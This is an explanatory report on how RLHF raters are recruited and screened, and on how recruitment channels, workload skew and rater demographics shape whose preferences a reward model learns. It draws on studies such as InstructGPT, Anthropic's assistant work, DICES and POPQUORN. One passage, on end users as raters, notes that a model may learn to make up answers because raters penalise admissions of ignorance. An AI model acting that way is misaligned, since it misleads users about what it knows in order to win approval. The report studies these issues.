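# How raters for RLHF are recruited, and whose preferences the models learn

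## What raters do in RLHF and how recruitment selects them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, on people's judgments of its answers. The model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. That makes it fluent, but a likely continuation of a web page is often a poor answer to a question, and nobody has managed to write code that captures what makes an answer good. People can usually tell which of two answers is better, even when they could not have written either. RLHF collects thousands of these choices and trains the model to give the kind of answers people pick.

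The people who choose are also called labelers, annotators, evaluators or crowdworkers; this report uses "rater" for all of them. There may be very few of them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to produce the data for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. They acknowledged that the result reflected the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)" and not any broader notion of human values.

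### From one choice to a trained model

In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to summarize Reddit posts, and raters compared its summaries. In one post, a bride-to-be whose mother left when she was 14 worries that she will break down while trying on wedding dresses in front of her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble with her bridal party. The model wrote two summaries of this post, which served as the prompt (the text the model has to respond to). In summary A, she doubts whether to try on dresses at all and whether the bridal party can get things done. In summary B, she expects to turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. A covers more of the post but contains an error, since she never says she might not try on dresses. B is accurate but leaves out most of the story.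 Of the seven raters who judged the pair, four chose A and three chose B.

Each of those choices is a preference comparison, though the format varies by project. Stiennon and colleagues had raters mark their confidence on a nine-point scale. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between four and nine answers at once and asked for a ranking, which breaks down into 6 to 36 pairs. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had raters chat with a model from the AI company Anthropic and pick one of two replies at every turn. In all three projects, the reward model trained on much the same kind of data, records of which of two answers a rater preferred.

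The reward model is a second language model whose final layer the developer has replaced, so that it puts out a single number where it used to put out words. That number is a score for an answer. To get from choices to scores, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, describe it as part of the standard recipe since 2017:

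P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for them, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. The sigmoid is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where e is about 2.718 and x is the gap between the scores, r(A) − r(B). It turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Adding ten points to both scores would not change P, because P depends only on the gap.

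Suppose the reward model scores the wedding post's summary A at 1.3 and summary B at 1.0. The gap of 0.3 gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.3)), or about 0.57, that a rater chooses A. This is close to the actual vote of four in seven, so the scores fit well. Training looks for scores that fit all the comparisons at once. When the reward model gives a low probability to the choice a rater made, training adjusts the model to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. If someone who puts accuracy first replaced one of the four raters who chose A, the vote would become three to four, the best-fitting gap would be about −0.3, and B would get the higher score.

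The formula has no term for the rater, so each answer gets one score regardless of who was asked. Training a single reward model on everyone's comparisons in this way is called pooling. Stiennon and colleagues also gave most pairs to only one rater so they could cover more pairs. If the wedding post had been one of those pairs, the data would have contained only an "A" or a "B", with no sign that people disagreed.

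This is an extreme case, which the researchers picked from pairs that had split the raters. Across their training data, two raters agreed 72% of the time. Much of the remaining disagreement is probably noise, because the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time on a subset of pairs. Random errors mostly cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons, but a preference that most raters share, such as favoring coverage over accuracy, does not, and the reward model cannot distinguish it from quality.

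The last stage needs no raters. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score as the model drifts from its starting point, partly because the scores are less reliable for text unlike anything the raters saw. For InstructGPT, a reward model trained on a few dozen people's choices scored 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the raters' comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization, but the rater's job is the same.

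Raters are no longer the only source of the training signal. Lambert (2025), in the regularly updated textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes several others. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced, people write a list of principles and a language model decides which of two answers fits them better. AI judges also grade answers against checklists written for a particular prompt. For mathematics and some instructions, a program can check whether the answer is right. Much of the shift is due to price. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI comparison less than a cent. Yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Recruitment affects a model only through the part of the training signal that comes from raters, and the size of that part is not public for the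 latest models.

### Channels, interfaces and panels

Developers find raters through five main recruitment channels, and a project can use more than one.

- An open platform, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, is a website where people with an account pick up small tasks at a posted price. The developer sets conditions for who may take the task, and whoever meets them can start.
- On a freelance marketplace, such as Upwork, the developer hires individuals and can easily pay them by the hour.
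- A vendor, such as Scale AI or Lionbridge, recruits, manages and pays the raters under a contract with the developer. Some vendors specialize in experts such as physicians or programmers.
- A panel is a group that a developer or a survey firm assembles for the purpose and can go back to, often with a record of each member's age, gender and so on. It is the natural choice where the raters are meant to stand for a population.
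- Volunteers and users compare answers unpaid, on a public site such as Arena, which shows visitors replies from two unnamed models, or inside a product like ChatGPT. Lambert notes that some companies train on such choices and others only use them to evaluate models.

Raters and the software they work in can come from different sources. A developer that has "built its own platform" for human feedback may have built only the interface where raters read and choose. Stiennon and colleagues wrote their own website for collecting comparisons, but found the raters through Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge. Bai and colleagues built their own chat window for workers from Mechanical Turk and Upwork. A project can also use a crowdwork platform's software without recruiting its workers. *SciFix* (2023), a project on correcting factual errors in scientific claims that had nothing to do with RLHF, ran its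 annotation on Mechanical Turk's software, but the annotators were three of the authors and three of their acquaintances.

A custom interface changes what the developer measures. Stiennon and colleagues, for instance, used one to have raters write down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post would have missed. Developers can also choose a custom panel to change whose judgment they measure, but neither change can substitute for the other. If the raters are unrepresentative, a carefully designed interface will still record only their preferences, though very precisely.

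### Six points at which the people narrow

The number of people falls at six points between the population a model is for and the raters whose choices train it. Suppose a developer wants an assistant that advises the adults of one country on household budgets. The country has ten million adults, 35% of them over 55. They are the target population, the people whose preferences the data should represent. The developer recruits raters on an open platform.

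| Point | People left | Share over 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | 10,000,000 | 35% |
| 1. Within reach of the channel | 40,000 | 10% |
| 2. Eligible | 6,000 | 12% |
| 3. Sign up | 500 | 10% |
| 4. Pass screening | 120 | 8% |
| 5. Stay | 60 | 10% |
| 6. Do most of the work | 12 | 0% |

The choice of recruitment channel is the first step that limits who can become a rater. Only 40,000 adults in the country have an account on the platform, and they form the sampling frame, the set of people the channel can reach. Survey researchers have long worried about this step. *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) gives the example of a study of Dutch adolescents that recruits through high schools. Adolescents who are not in school have no chance of being sampled, so the results hold only for those in school, however many students the study recruits from the same schools.

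Next the developer admits only accounts with a long record of approved tasks, which leaves 6,000. Real projects routinely set such conditions. Bai and colleagues, for example, invited only US-based Mechanical Turk workers who held the platform's "master" qualification. Self-selection then reduces the 6,000 to 500, the people who happen to see the task during the five days it is online, have time to do it and think the pay is worth it.

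Screening takes the 500 down to 120. The test in this project compares each recruit's choices with the developer's own, as one part of the InstructGPT test did. A test like that removes careless people. It also removes careful people who disagree with the researchers, and the score alone does not show which is which. Of the 120 who pass, half are gone after a week of paid training, some because they lose interest and some because the developer lets them go. (Stiennon and colleagues kept their good raters throughout and fired the weakest.)

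The sixth point is the easiest to overlook because no raters leave. The remaining 60 raters make 30,000 comparisons, but 12 enthusiasts do 2,000 each while the other 48 do 125 each. Those 12 therefore supply 80% of the data and have roughly 80% of the influence on a pooled reward model. This proportion is plausible, since roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data at one stage of the project by Bai and colleagues. In the invented project, all six raters over 55 are among the 48. Together they make 750 comparisons, or 2.5% of the total, although people over 55 are 35% of the population.

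Sixty people drawn at random from the ten million would include about 21 over 55, give or take a few, so the fall in numbers explains little of the skew in the table. *TED-On* (2019), a framework for errors in research on online behavior, separates random sampling error from systematic sampling error, which arises when some people are less likely to be selected than others. Most of the skew is systematic, and it enters mainly at two places. The choice of platform cuts the over-55s' share from 35% to 10%, and the uneven workload leaves them with only 2.5% of the comparisons. Screening rejects three-quarters of the applicants but barely changes the age mix, though it may well have narrowed the group in some way that the developer did not record, such as how far its members share the researchers' taste. A developer who reported only that 10% of its raters were over 55 would be accurate but would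 overstate their influence fourfold.

Leaving some groups out of the rater pool doesn't necessarily change how the assistant turns out. It matters only where the missing people would have chosen differently from the people who took part. Older and younger people may well agree on which of two explanations of a mortgage is clearer, but quite possibly disagree on how much risk to take with their savings. Counting the raters in each group isn't enough to find out whether leaving a group out matters. Researchers have to compare the two groups' choices, and then the models trained on those choices.

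Outsiders could not fill in the table for most real models. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families from five companies and found that developers mostly describe how raters compare answers but give few details about how they select and train raters. For OpenAI's GPT series, Chalkidis found nothing on hiring or screening raters after the InstructGPT paper. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, several "data work platforms" engage and manage its workers.

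## Deciding whose judgment a task needs

In the budgeting example, the target population was the adults of one country. A real developer has to choose the target population, and all adults are only one option. Suppose a bank buys the assistant and puts it in its app, where a user asks whether to take out a loan to save a brother's failing shop. Answer A compares interest rates and explains how to apply. Answer B explains what would happen to the household if the shop closed anyway, and suggests a smaller gift from savings. At least six kinds of people have some claim to decide which answer is better.

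### Six candidates

The developer is accountable for the product, in court if necessary, and its staff can apply one standard to tens of thousands of comparisons. But if only the developer's judgment counts, a few employees of one company decide how a model advises millions of people who had no say in it.

Paying customers, in this case the bank, know what they bought the assistant for and will leave if it does something else. But their interests can differ from the users'. The bank earns money on loans and might well prefer answer A. Ouyang and colleagues had the same worry about OpenAI's customers, since a company may want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which isn't necessarily what those people want.

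End users know what they were asking for and are affected by the result, but people can like an answer that serves them badly. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, warn that raters may prefer a short, simple answer to a scientific question over an adequate one. A model may even learn to make something up, because raters would mark it down for admitting that it doesn't know.

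An answer can also affect people who never asked the question, such as the user's spouse and brother. They bear part of any harm, which is the obvious reason to consult them. González Barman and colleagues add that people on the margins of a group often notice what the rest overlook. In primatology, for instance, explanations of social hierarchies centered on males until more women entered the field and noticed the active role of females. Choosing whom to consult is difficult because a general-purpose assistant affects different people with every prompt, and the spouse and the brother may want opposite things. The law can also limit whom a company can recruit. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they could not hire contractors by demographic criteria, so they asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging sensitive speech.

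Subject experts can tell whether the advice is correct, which the other candidates often can't. A debt adviser would catch a wrong repayment figure in answer A. But knowing about loans isn't enough to decide how much anyone is morally obliged to do for a brother, and the more a prompt depends on that question, the less useful the expertise is.

The case for recruiting raters from the general public is strongest when a model is so widely used that it affects even people who don't use it. A broad panel, such as the international one behind the PRISM dataset, gives no company or profession a special say. But most members of the public can't judge a technical answer, and a majority can outvote the people with the most at stake.

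Ouyang and colleagues asked "Who are we aligning to?" about their own model and answered that it was a mixture of raters, researchers and customers. The raters compared answers as paid workers, following instructions written by the researchers, who also settled edge cases in a shared chat room. The customers supplied most of the prompts, but they were not representative of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist whose first members were its own employees, which biased the group toward the company's networks. The raters could not see what a customer meant to do with an answer. People who would be affected by the model but did not use it had no part in the process.

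The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to train one model that matches everyone's preferences. As one option, they suggested a model that can adopt the preferences of different groups, though somebody would still have to choose the groups, and the model could still affect people outside them.

### Applying a standard or giving an opinion

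The developer can put the loan question to raters in two ways. It can set a standard, such as "prefer the answer that explains the risks to the household". Every rater should then choose B, even one who finds it preachy, and the developer can mark a choice of A as a mistake. Or it can ask which answer the rater would rather receive. In that case neither choice is a mistake, and the result depends on who is in the pool.

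Suppose 70% of younger raters prefer response A and 70% of older raters prefer response B. If 80% of the pool is young, A gets 62% of the choices (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). If 80% is old, A gets 38%. A reward model trained on the pooled choices would score A higher in the first case and B higher in the second, even though each group's preferences are the same in both. The choice of raters therefore matters more when the developer asks for their opinions than when it gives them a standard to apply. With a standard, raters mainly need to understand it and apply it carefully, and the model largely learns the developer's preference.

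A developer can change the results a good deal by giving the same raters different instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. If one answer was more helpful and the other more truthful, a conscientious rater could have chosen the first during training and the second during evaluation.

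Standards seldom cover every case, however. The evaluation instructions defined all three qualities with examples (for instance, a helpful answer shouldn't assume that "football" means American football). In borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. People disagree most about borderline cases, so a rater's background can still matter even when the guidelines are detailed.

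The choice of raters matters more because most disagreement between them isn't carelessness. In *Position*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) separate errors, such as a misread instruction, from legitimate differences in judgment. They cite an analysis of two public preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Some raters gave more weight to accuracy, others to brevity or tone. The researchers on the summarization project may have differed in this way too, so some of their disagreement may not have been noise.

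### Where background predicts ratings

When raters can legitimately disagree, it matters who is chosen. Whether to choose them by age, race or gender depends on whether those traits predict how people rate.

Safety seems a likely place to find such differences. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 people in the US, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups based on three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. Each rater judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered 16 questions per conversation, on harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy breaches, and a single "yes" meant that the rater considered the conversation unsafe. The researchers dropped 19 raters for low-quality work, such as suspiciously fast answers or the same label every time. That left 104 ratings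 per conversation, while most projects collect three to five. In a second part, 173 raters in the US and India covered 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 ratings each.

The clearest split in the 350 conversations was between the crowd and the company's own safety experts. The crowd's majority vote differed from the expert label in 34% of conversations. In 30%, only the expert considered the conversation unsafe, and in 4%, only the crowd did. The conversations were deliberately provocative, so the gap would probably be smaller in everyday use. The figures also don't show who was right. The experts write the rater guidelines and so know the standard best, but they may be stricter than the people who use the chatbot.

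Differences within the crowd are harder to establish. Aroyo and colleagues found that raters in some groups agreed with one another more than raters in other groups did. Latine raters agreed most by one measure, and White raters by two others. They concluded that some demographic traits influence perceptions of safety more than others. Each racial or ethnic group had only 13 to 25 raters, so a few unusual people could shift such results.

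Pei and Jurgens (2023) used more raters and more varied tasks in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*. Their dataset, POPQUORN, contains 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people recruited through Prolific, a company with a large pool of paid research participants. The samples matched the US population on sex, age and race. In two of the four tasks, people gave opinions on a five-point scale, with 262 rating how offensive Reddit comments were and 506 rating how polite work emails were. In the other two, people rewrote emails to be more polite or answered questions about a passage of text.

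Different rater traits stood out even on two fairly similar tasks, judging how offensive comments were and how polite emails were. Black raters found the same comments 0.29 points more offensive on average than White raters did, and people aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points more offensive than those aged 18 to 25 did. Men and women barely differed, and education made no significant difference. On politeness, however, raters with a college degree scored the same emails 0.15 points lower than those who had only finished high school.

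On the reading questions, raters with graduate degrees did somewhat better than those with a high school education, and several middle-aged groups did better than the youngest. These are differences in accuracy, not in values. A developer who needs correct answers should check them against the passage or choose more accurate raters, since balancing the raters' demographics would not correct wrong answers.

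The group differences in POPQUORN may be less solid than they look. The original analysis allowed for some comments being worse than others, but not for some raters being harsher than others. Each person rated 50 comments, so if a handful of 60-to-64-year-olds happened to be harsh, the analysis would have treated their hundreds of ratings as independent evidence about that age group. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalyzed the offensiveness ratings with a separate baseline for each rater, after which no demographic trait had a clear effect on its own. Their method pulls small, uncertain effects toward zero, so this doesn't prove that the groups agree, but researchers can't reliably use these data to separate a group's view from the habits of the individuals who happened to represent it.

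The effects that remained were combinations of factors. Older raters' scores, for example, rose more steeply with the number of hateful words in a comment. In a separate hate-speech dataset, neither age nor politics had a clear effect alone, but older people gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives and higher ratings among liberals. A developer who balanced that pool by age alone would have missed this. Maurer and colleagues split the more than 4,300 raters in a third dataset into two similar groups. The only rater characteristic that had an effect on its own in both groups was a moral attitude, how much importance people gave to protecting the vulnerable. About half of all the effects they found in one group did not appear in the other.

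Group differences of this size explain little of the variation between individual ratings. If the averages of two equally large groups differ by 0.3 points, roughly the gap between Black and White raters on offensiveness, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, group membership accounts for about 2% of the variance (0.15², because each group's average is 0.15 from the overall average). On the same assumptions, even the widest racial gap in those data, 0.59 points between Black and Hispanic raters, would account for only about 9%. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) cites 2025 work by Alipour and colleagues in which the difficulty of the text and the sensitivity of the individual rater explained more variance than demographics did. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) cites other 2025 studies that found a person's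 earlier ratings or stated values predict new ratings better than demographic labels do.

Even 2% can matter in RLHF, because a shared leaning doesn't average out across thousands of comparisons. But if most of the variation lies between individuals, the personal tastes of the busiest members of a team of 40 may also shape the reward model, and balancing the team's demographics does little to prevent that.

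Personal advice is closer to what people now ask of assistants than offensive Reddit comments are. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 short dilemmas with the help of a language model. In one, a manager who fears layoffs as much as the team does wonders whether to admit it. For each dilemma, ten people chose between two courses of action, one of which expressed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. They were asked to pick the one they personally thought was better, so their backgrounds could easily have affected their answers.

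How often the 550 raters chose the empathetic action hardly varied by demographic group. People from the US, from England and from elsewhere all chose it 42% of the time, women 41% and men 43%. Raters aged 18 to 34, the youngest group, were slightly higher at 47%. Most raters came from the US and the UK, which limits how far the result generalizes. More importantly, each figure averages over hundreds of dilemmas. One group might favor empathy toward relatives and another toward colleagues, and both could still average 42%. The study shows that these groups are about equally inclined to recommend empathy, but not that they would give the same advice in the same situation.

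Judgments of whole conversations may depend more on age than on politics or ethnicity. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and the UK chat with two unnamed models at once, on topics of their choice, and pick the better one. They used the participants' choices to rank 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

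Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so part of these shifts is noise. The noise also affects the shifts by ethnicity and politics, and age still stands out. But older and younger people may have talked about different things, so a model could drop in the ranking because of the topics rather than anyone's taste in answers. The researchers also work for Prolific, which sells access to participants and benefits if developers conclude they need demographically balanced samples.

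### Can a prompt stand in for a rater?

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers have a reason to look for substitutes. One is demographic prompting, in which the developer tells a language model to answer as, say, a Black woman in her sixties with a college degree. If this worked, developers could fill gaps in a rater pool without recruiting anyone.

Occhipinti and colleagues tested it on 23 open models with ratings from 971 people, including those in POPQUORN. They compared each model's predicted spread of ratings with the real spread in the group that the prompt described. Averages can hide a lot here. Four men and four women rated the same angry comment about laws on women's bodies. The men gave it 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women gave it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but the men nearly agree and the women don't. To capture this, the researchers used a similarity score:

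s = 1 − D/4

D is the share of ratings that would have to move for one spread to match the other, multiplied by the number of steps they would have to move. On a five-point scale D can't exceed 4, so s runs from 0 (the two spreads are at opposite ends) to 1 (a perfect match). If a model put all its probability on 1 and the whole group had chosen 3, D would be 2 and s would be 0.5. For the angry comment, one large model scored 0.91 when told to answer as a man. It scored 0.67 when told to answer as a woman, with 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all".

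Without any profile, the models came closest to White, college-educated raters. Adding profiles, which were meant to correct such defaults, moved instruction-tuned models (the kind people chat with) closer to majority groups and further from minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, and combining two traits made it worse. The gains and losses canceled out, so the average over all groups barely changed, and a developer who looked only at that average would have missed that the method failed the groups it was meant to add.

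Describing raters in more detail did not fix the method when Kamruzzaman and colleagues tried every combination of the available traits on five smaller open models and five tasks. Agreement with human raters usually peaked with one to three traits and was worse with the full set. Part of this pattern comes from comparing the best prompts of each length. With eight traits, there are 56 ways to name three and only one way to name all eight, so the best three-trait prompt had many more chances to score well. But some of the losses were large. Adding race to the prompt in the politeness task lowered one model's agreement with humans from 0.35 to 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

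In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), by contrast, making the simulated person almost 16 years older changed the models' moral ratings only slightly, by at most 0.22 scale points and usually by less than 0.10. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that models also fail to reproduce individual people's answers when given richer descriptions of them. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) examined labels that models chose but no human rater did. Larger models were more confident in those labels than smaller ones, so a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it can replace a rater.

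These tests don't rule out real differences between demographic groups. A prompt may fail because the trait reveals little about a person's views, or because the model misrepresents what people with that trait think. The results of Occhipinti and colleagues point to the second explanation for minority groups, since the profiles moved the models away from those groups' actual answers. The reanalysis by Maurer and colleagues, which involved no simulated raters, is better evidence for the first. Both explanations make demographics a weak proxy for values. A developer who cares about attitudes to debt or family duty would learn more by asking raters about those attitudes, and by keeping a record of their past choices, than by recording only age and race. Demographics are still useful for noticing which groups are missing from the rater pool, and prompts can't make up for missing groups. The strongest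 commercial models might simulate people better than these open ones, but a developer would need real raters from each group to find out.

### Matching raters to tasks

Prompts whose answers depend on contested values may be a small part of a developer's data. Raters tagged 7.7% of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model training data as requests for opinionated content and 1.1% as requests for a moral judgment. The data came from business customers and developers in the early 2020s, and assistants that people consult about their own lives probably receive more such requests. Even so, a developer can use a representative panel only for the prompts where people's values differ.

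Those prompts are worth the expense because a model tends to give everyone the same advice, even on questions that divide people. When human raters in a study by Taubenfeld and colleagues were evenly divided on a dilemma, a typical model still recommended the same action more than 90% of the time when told to commit to one. Ten models from different companies agreed with one another more than 80% of the time.

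A single prompt can also contain several kinds of task. The loan question involves a calculation, a choice of wording and a judgment about family, and the developer can send each part to different people.

| Kind of task | Example from the budgeting assistant | Suitable raters | What to ask them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Is the quoted interest rate the current one? | Careful readers with a reliable source, or a program where one can check | Whether the answer matches the source |
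| Technical | Is the total cost of the loan right, including tax? | People with proven skill in the subject | Whether the answer meets a professional standard |
| Stylistic | Which of two correct explanations is clearer? | End users of varied age and education | Which answer they would rather receive |
| Safety | Does the answer push someone in debt toward a dangerous loan? | Safety experts, plus people whom the advice could harm | Whether it breaks a written rule and, separately, whether they find it harmful |
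| Contested values | Should the user risk the household's savings for a brother? | A sample of the target population, with extra raters from the groups most affected | Their own view, with a record of relevant attitudes and of who chose what |

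## Recruiting on Mechanical Turk

For years, Amazon Mechanical Turk was one of the quickest places for developers to find raters. Amazon launched the open platform in 2005 and closed it on September 30, 2026. Turk workers supplied about 80% of the data in the Anthropic project by Bai and colleagues. Researchers in many fields studied the platform's workforce while it was open, and from their work we can trace fairly closely how its rules determined who ended up rating.

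### How the platform worked

Amazon called each job a human intelligence task, or HIT, and whoever posted it a requester. A requester who wanted 1,000 preference comparisons might post them at 50 cents each, set a time limit and accept only workers in the US. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, workers chose from a list of tasks they qualified for, and after each submission they were shown another similar task. The requester had 30 days to approve the work and pay for it, or to reject it. Amazon also charged the requester a fee. According to *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (Shimoni and Axelrod, 2025), this was 40% of the worker's pay for batches of more than nine participants, plus 5% for workers with the Masters qualification. At those rates, a 50-cent comparison by a Master would have cost the requester about 73 cents.

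Under these rules, a requester could decide who was eligible for a task but could not choose which eligible workers took it. The people with the most free time, or the greatest need for the money, could take as many tasks as the requester and Amazon's daily limits allowed. Amazon paid workers outside the US in gift cards or, if they were eligible, through a US bank account. This probably made the work less attractive in many countries, even when a requester accepted workers from anywhere.

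The most common filter was the approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that requesters had accepted, but it was a weak one. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* points out that academic researchers usually have to pay everyone who finishes a study. A careless worker could therefore keep a nearly perfect record. Shimoni and Axelrod cite earlier work in which almost all Turk workers had an approval rate of at least 95%, the threshold many requesters set.

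The Masters qualification was more selective. Amazon granted it automatically to the workers who scored highest on approval rates, length of time on the platform and variety of work, and nobody could apply for it. Developers who required it to get careful raters also got older ones. In two experiments that Shimoni and Axelrod ran in 2024, Masters averaged 45 and 48 years old, while workers recruited without any requirement averaged 33.

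Requesters often didn't know whom they had hired. For *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), Rothschild, Wang and colleagues interviewed 52 people who had commissioned data work for AI systems, 46 of them on Turk. Many thought of the workers as the general public. One wanted to avoid favoring fluent English speakers but still filtered workers by their past approval rates. The interviewees disagreed about Masters. One had calculated that the surcharge saved money because the results were so much better. Another, who wanted a broad cross-section of workers, avoided Masters as an elite.

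### Anthropic's Turk workers

Bai and colleagues started by inviting US workers with Master status on Mechanical Turk. In ordinary chats, the workers chose the more helpful and honest reply. In a separate red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers gave some guidance (for example, that lying isn't helpful) but mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, so the workers' own tastes could influence the model a good deal. The researchers collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for red-teaming.

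To pick a core team, the researchers read only the conversations of the 20 or so workers who had produced most of the data, and put those who wrote well on a list of "select" workers. They therefore never considered careful workers who had chosen to do only a few conversations.

The researchers also hired people by the hour through Upwork. The select group grew to around 30, about half from each platform. Its members regularly received high-priority tasks and talked to the researchers every day on Slack. A second, larger group of Turk Masters mainly did red-teaming, on a less regular schedule.

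Although the two halves of the select group were similar in size, the Turk workers usually made 80 to 85% of its comparisons in a given week. The average Turk worker therefore contributed four to almost six times as much as the average Upwork worker. Bai and colleagues attribute this to Turk workers opting in to more work and being paid per task, which rewarded quick conversations. Someone who earns a fixed amount per conversation doubles their hourly income by finishing in half the time, whereas someone paid by the hour earns no more by hurrying. The researchers found it easier to get very high-quality conversations on Upwork, but the Turk workers had more influence on a reward model trained on the pooled data because they made more of the comparisons.

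The researchers also had to keep adjusting the pay per task. When they introduced a version of the model that took longer to reply, workers pointed out that they were earning less per hour, and the researchers raised the rate. They tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage and often gave Turk workers bonuses for time lost to technical problems.

Bai and colleagues also tried Turk workers without the Masters qualification and workers outside the US. They considered the data much lower in quality, but say they only spot-checked it and did no systematic study. Later research, described below, supports their preference for Masters. The case for excluding other countries is weaker. If the researchers judged these workers as they judged the core team, largely by their writing, they may have rejected people who write plain English as a second language but compare answers well. Whatever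 the reason, the exclusion left users outside the US unrepresented in the pool.

### Who the workers were

Anthropic sent both groups a demographic survey, which 115 general workers and 28 select workers answered. The closest comparison is *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023), which surveyed 500 US workers directly on Turk and another 505 through CloudResearch, whose software let requesters restrict a Turk task to workers the company had vetted.

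| | Anthropic, general (115) | Anthropic, select (28) | Turk, direct (500) | Turk, vetted by CloudResearch (505) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 46% | 36% | 50% |
| White | 82% | 68% | 75% | 79% |
| Black | 9% | 4% | 15% | 8% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1% | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| Asian | 3% | 11% | 4% | 9% |
| College degree | 64% | 71% | 82% | 65% |
| Typical age | 35–44 (median) | 35–44 (median) | 39 (mean) | 42 (mean) |

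Anthropic's general workers look much more like the vetted sample than the direct one, especially in gender and education. The direct sample is also less reliable, because only about a quarter of its members passed the researchers' quality tests, and people who click at random give unreliable answers about their education too. Anthropic's general workers were probably fairly typical of careful US Turk workers, though fewer were Hispanic or Asian.

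The workers were less typical of the country. About 19% of the US population was Hispanic or Latino in the 2020 census. The same share of the 115 general workers would have been about 22 people, but only one chose that category. Anthropic's form counted each person under a single ethnicity, so some Hispanic workers may have chosen "White", but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. More than a fifth of US adults are 65 or older, but only two of the general workers were, and none of the 28 select workers was over 54. Fewer than 40% of Americans over 25 have a bachelor's degree.

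Anthropic's published results don't cover politics. In the survey by Douglas and colleagues, the vetted workers preferred the Democratic Party to the Republican Party by 56% to 33%. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* cites early research in which Turk samples also leaned liberal. Anthropic's workers may well have leaned the same way.

The survey counted every respondent once, regardless of how much they worked. About half of the select group came from Upwork, but they made only 15 to 20% of the group's comparisons, so the select column doesn't show who made most of the comparisons. The answers were also anonymous, so Anthropic could not have matched them to the comparisons afterward, for instance to give underrepresented groups more weight.

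### Comparing Turk with other platforms

Researchers have mostly compared platforms by how attentively people answer surveys, which is easier to measure than whether they are good judges of a chatbot. Douglas and colleagues gave the same survey to 2,729 people in the US from five sources. They counted respondents as high-quality if they passed at least four of five attention checks and met several other conditions, such as taking at least three minutes and not sharing a location with another participant. Of the people recruited directly on Turk, 26% qualified, compared with 62% of the CloudResearch sample and 68% of people from Prolific, the research platform that supplied the raters for POPQUORN. About 53% qualified in each of the other two samples, a commercial panel and a group of students. The researchers paid every participant on Turk and Prolific 96 cents, but each high-quality respondent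 cost them $4.36 on Turk and $1.90 on Prolific.

The location rule may have excluded some honest people, as nearly half of the direct Turk sample failed it. But that sample also answered less consistently when the survey repeated a question about government investment in green energy. The correlation between first and second answers was 0.54 in the direct Turk sample and 0.87 in both the CloudResearch and Prolific samples. Since the CloudResearch respondents were also Turk workers, the problem had more to do with which workers a requester admitted than with the platform itself.

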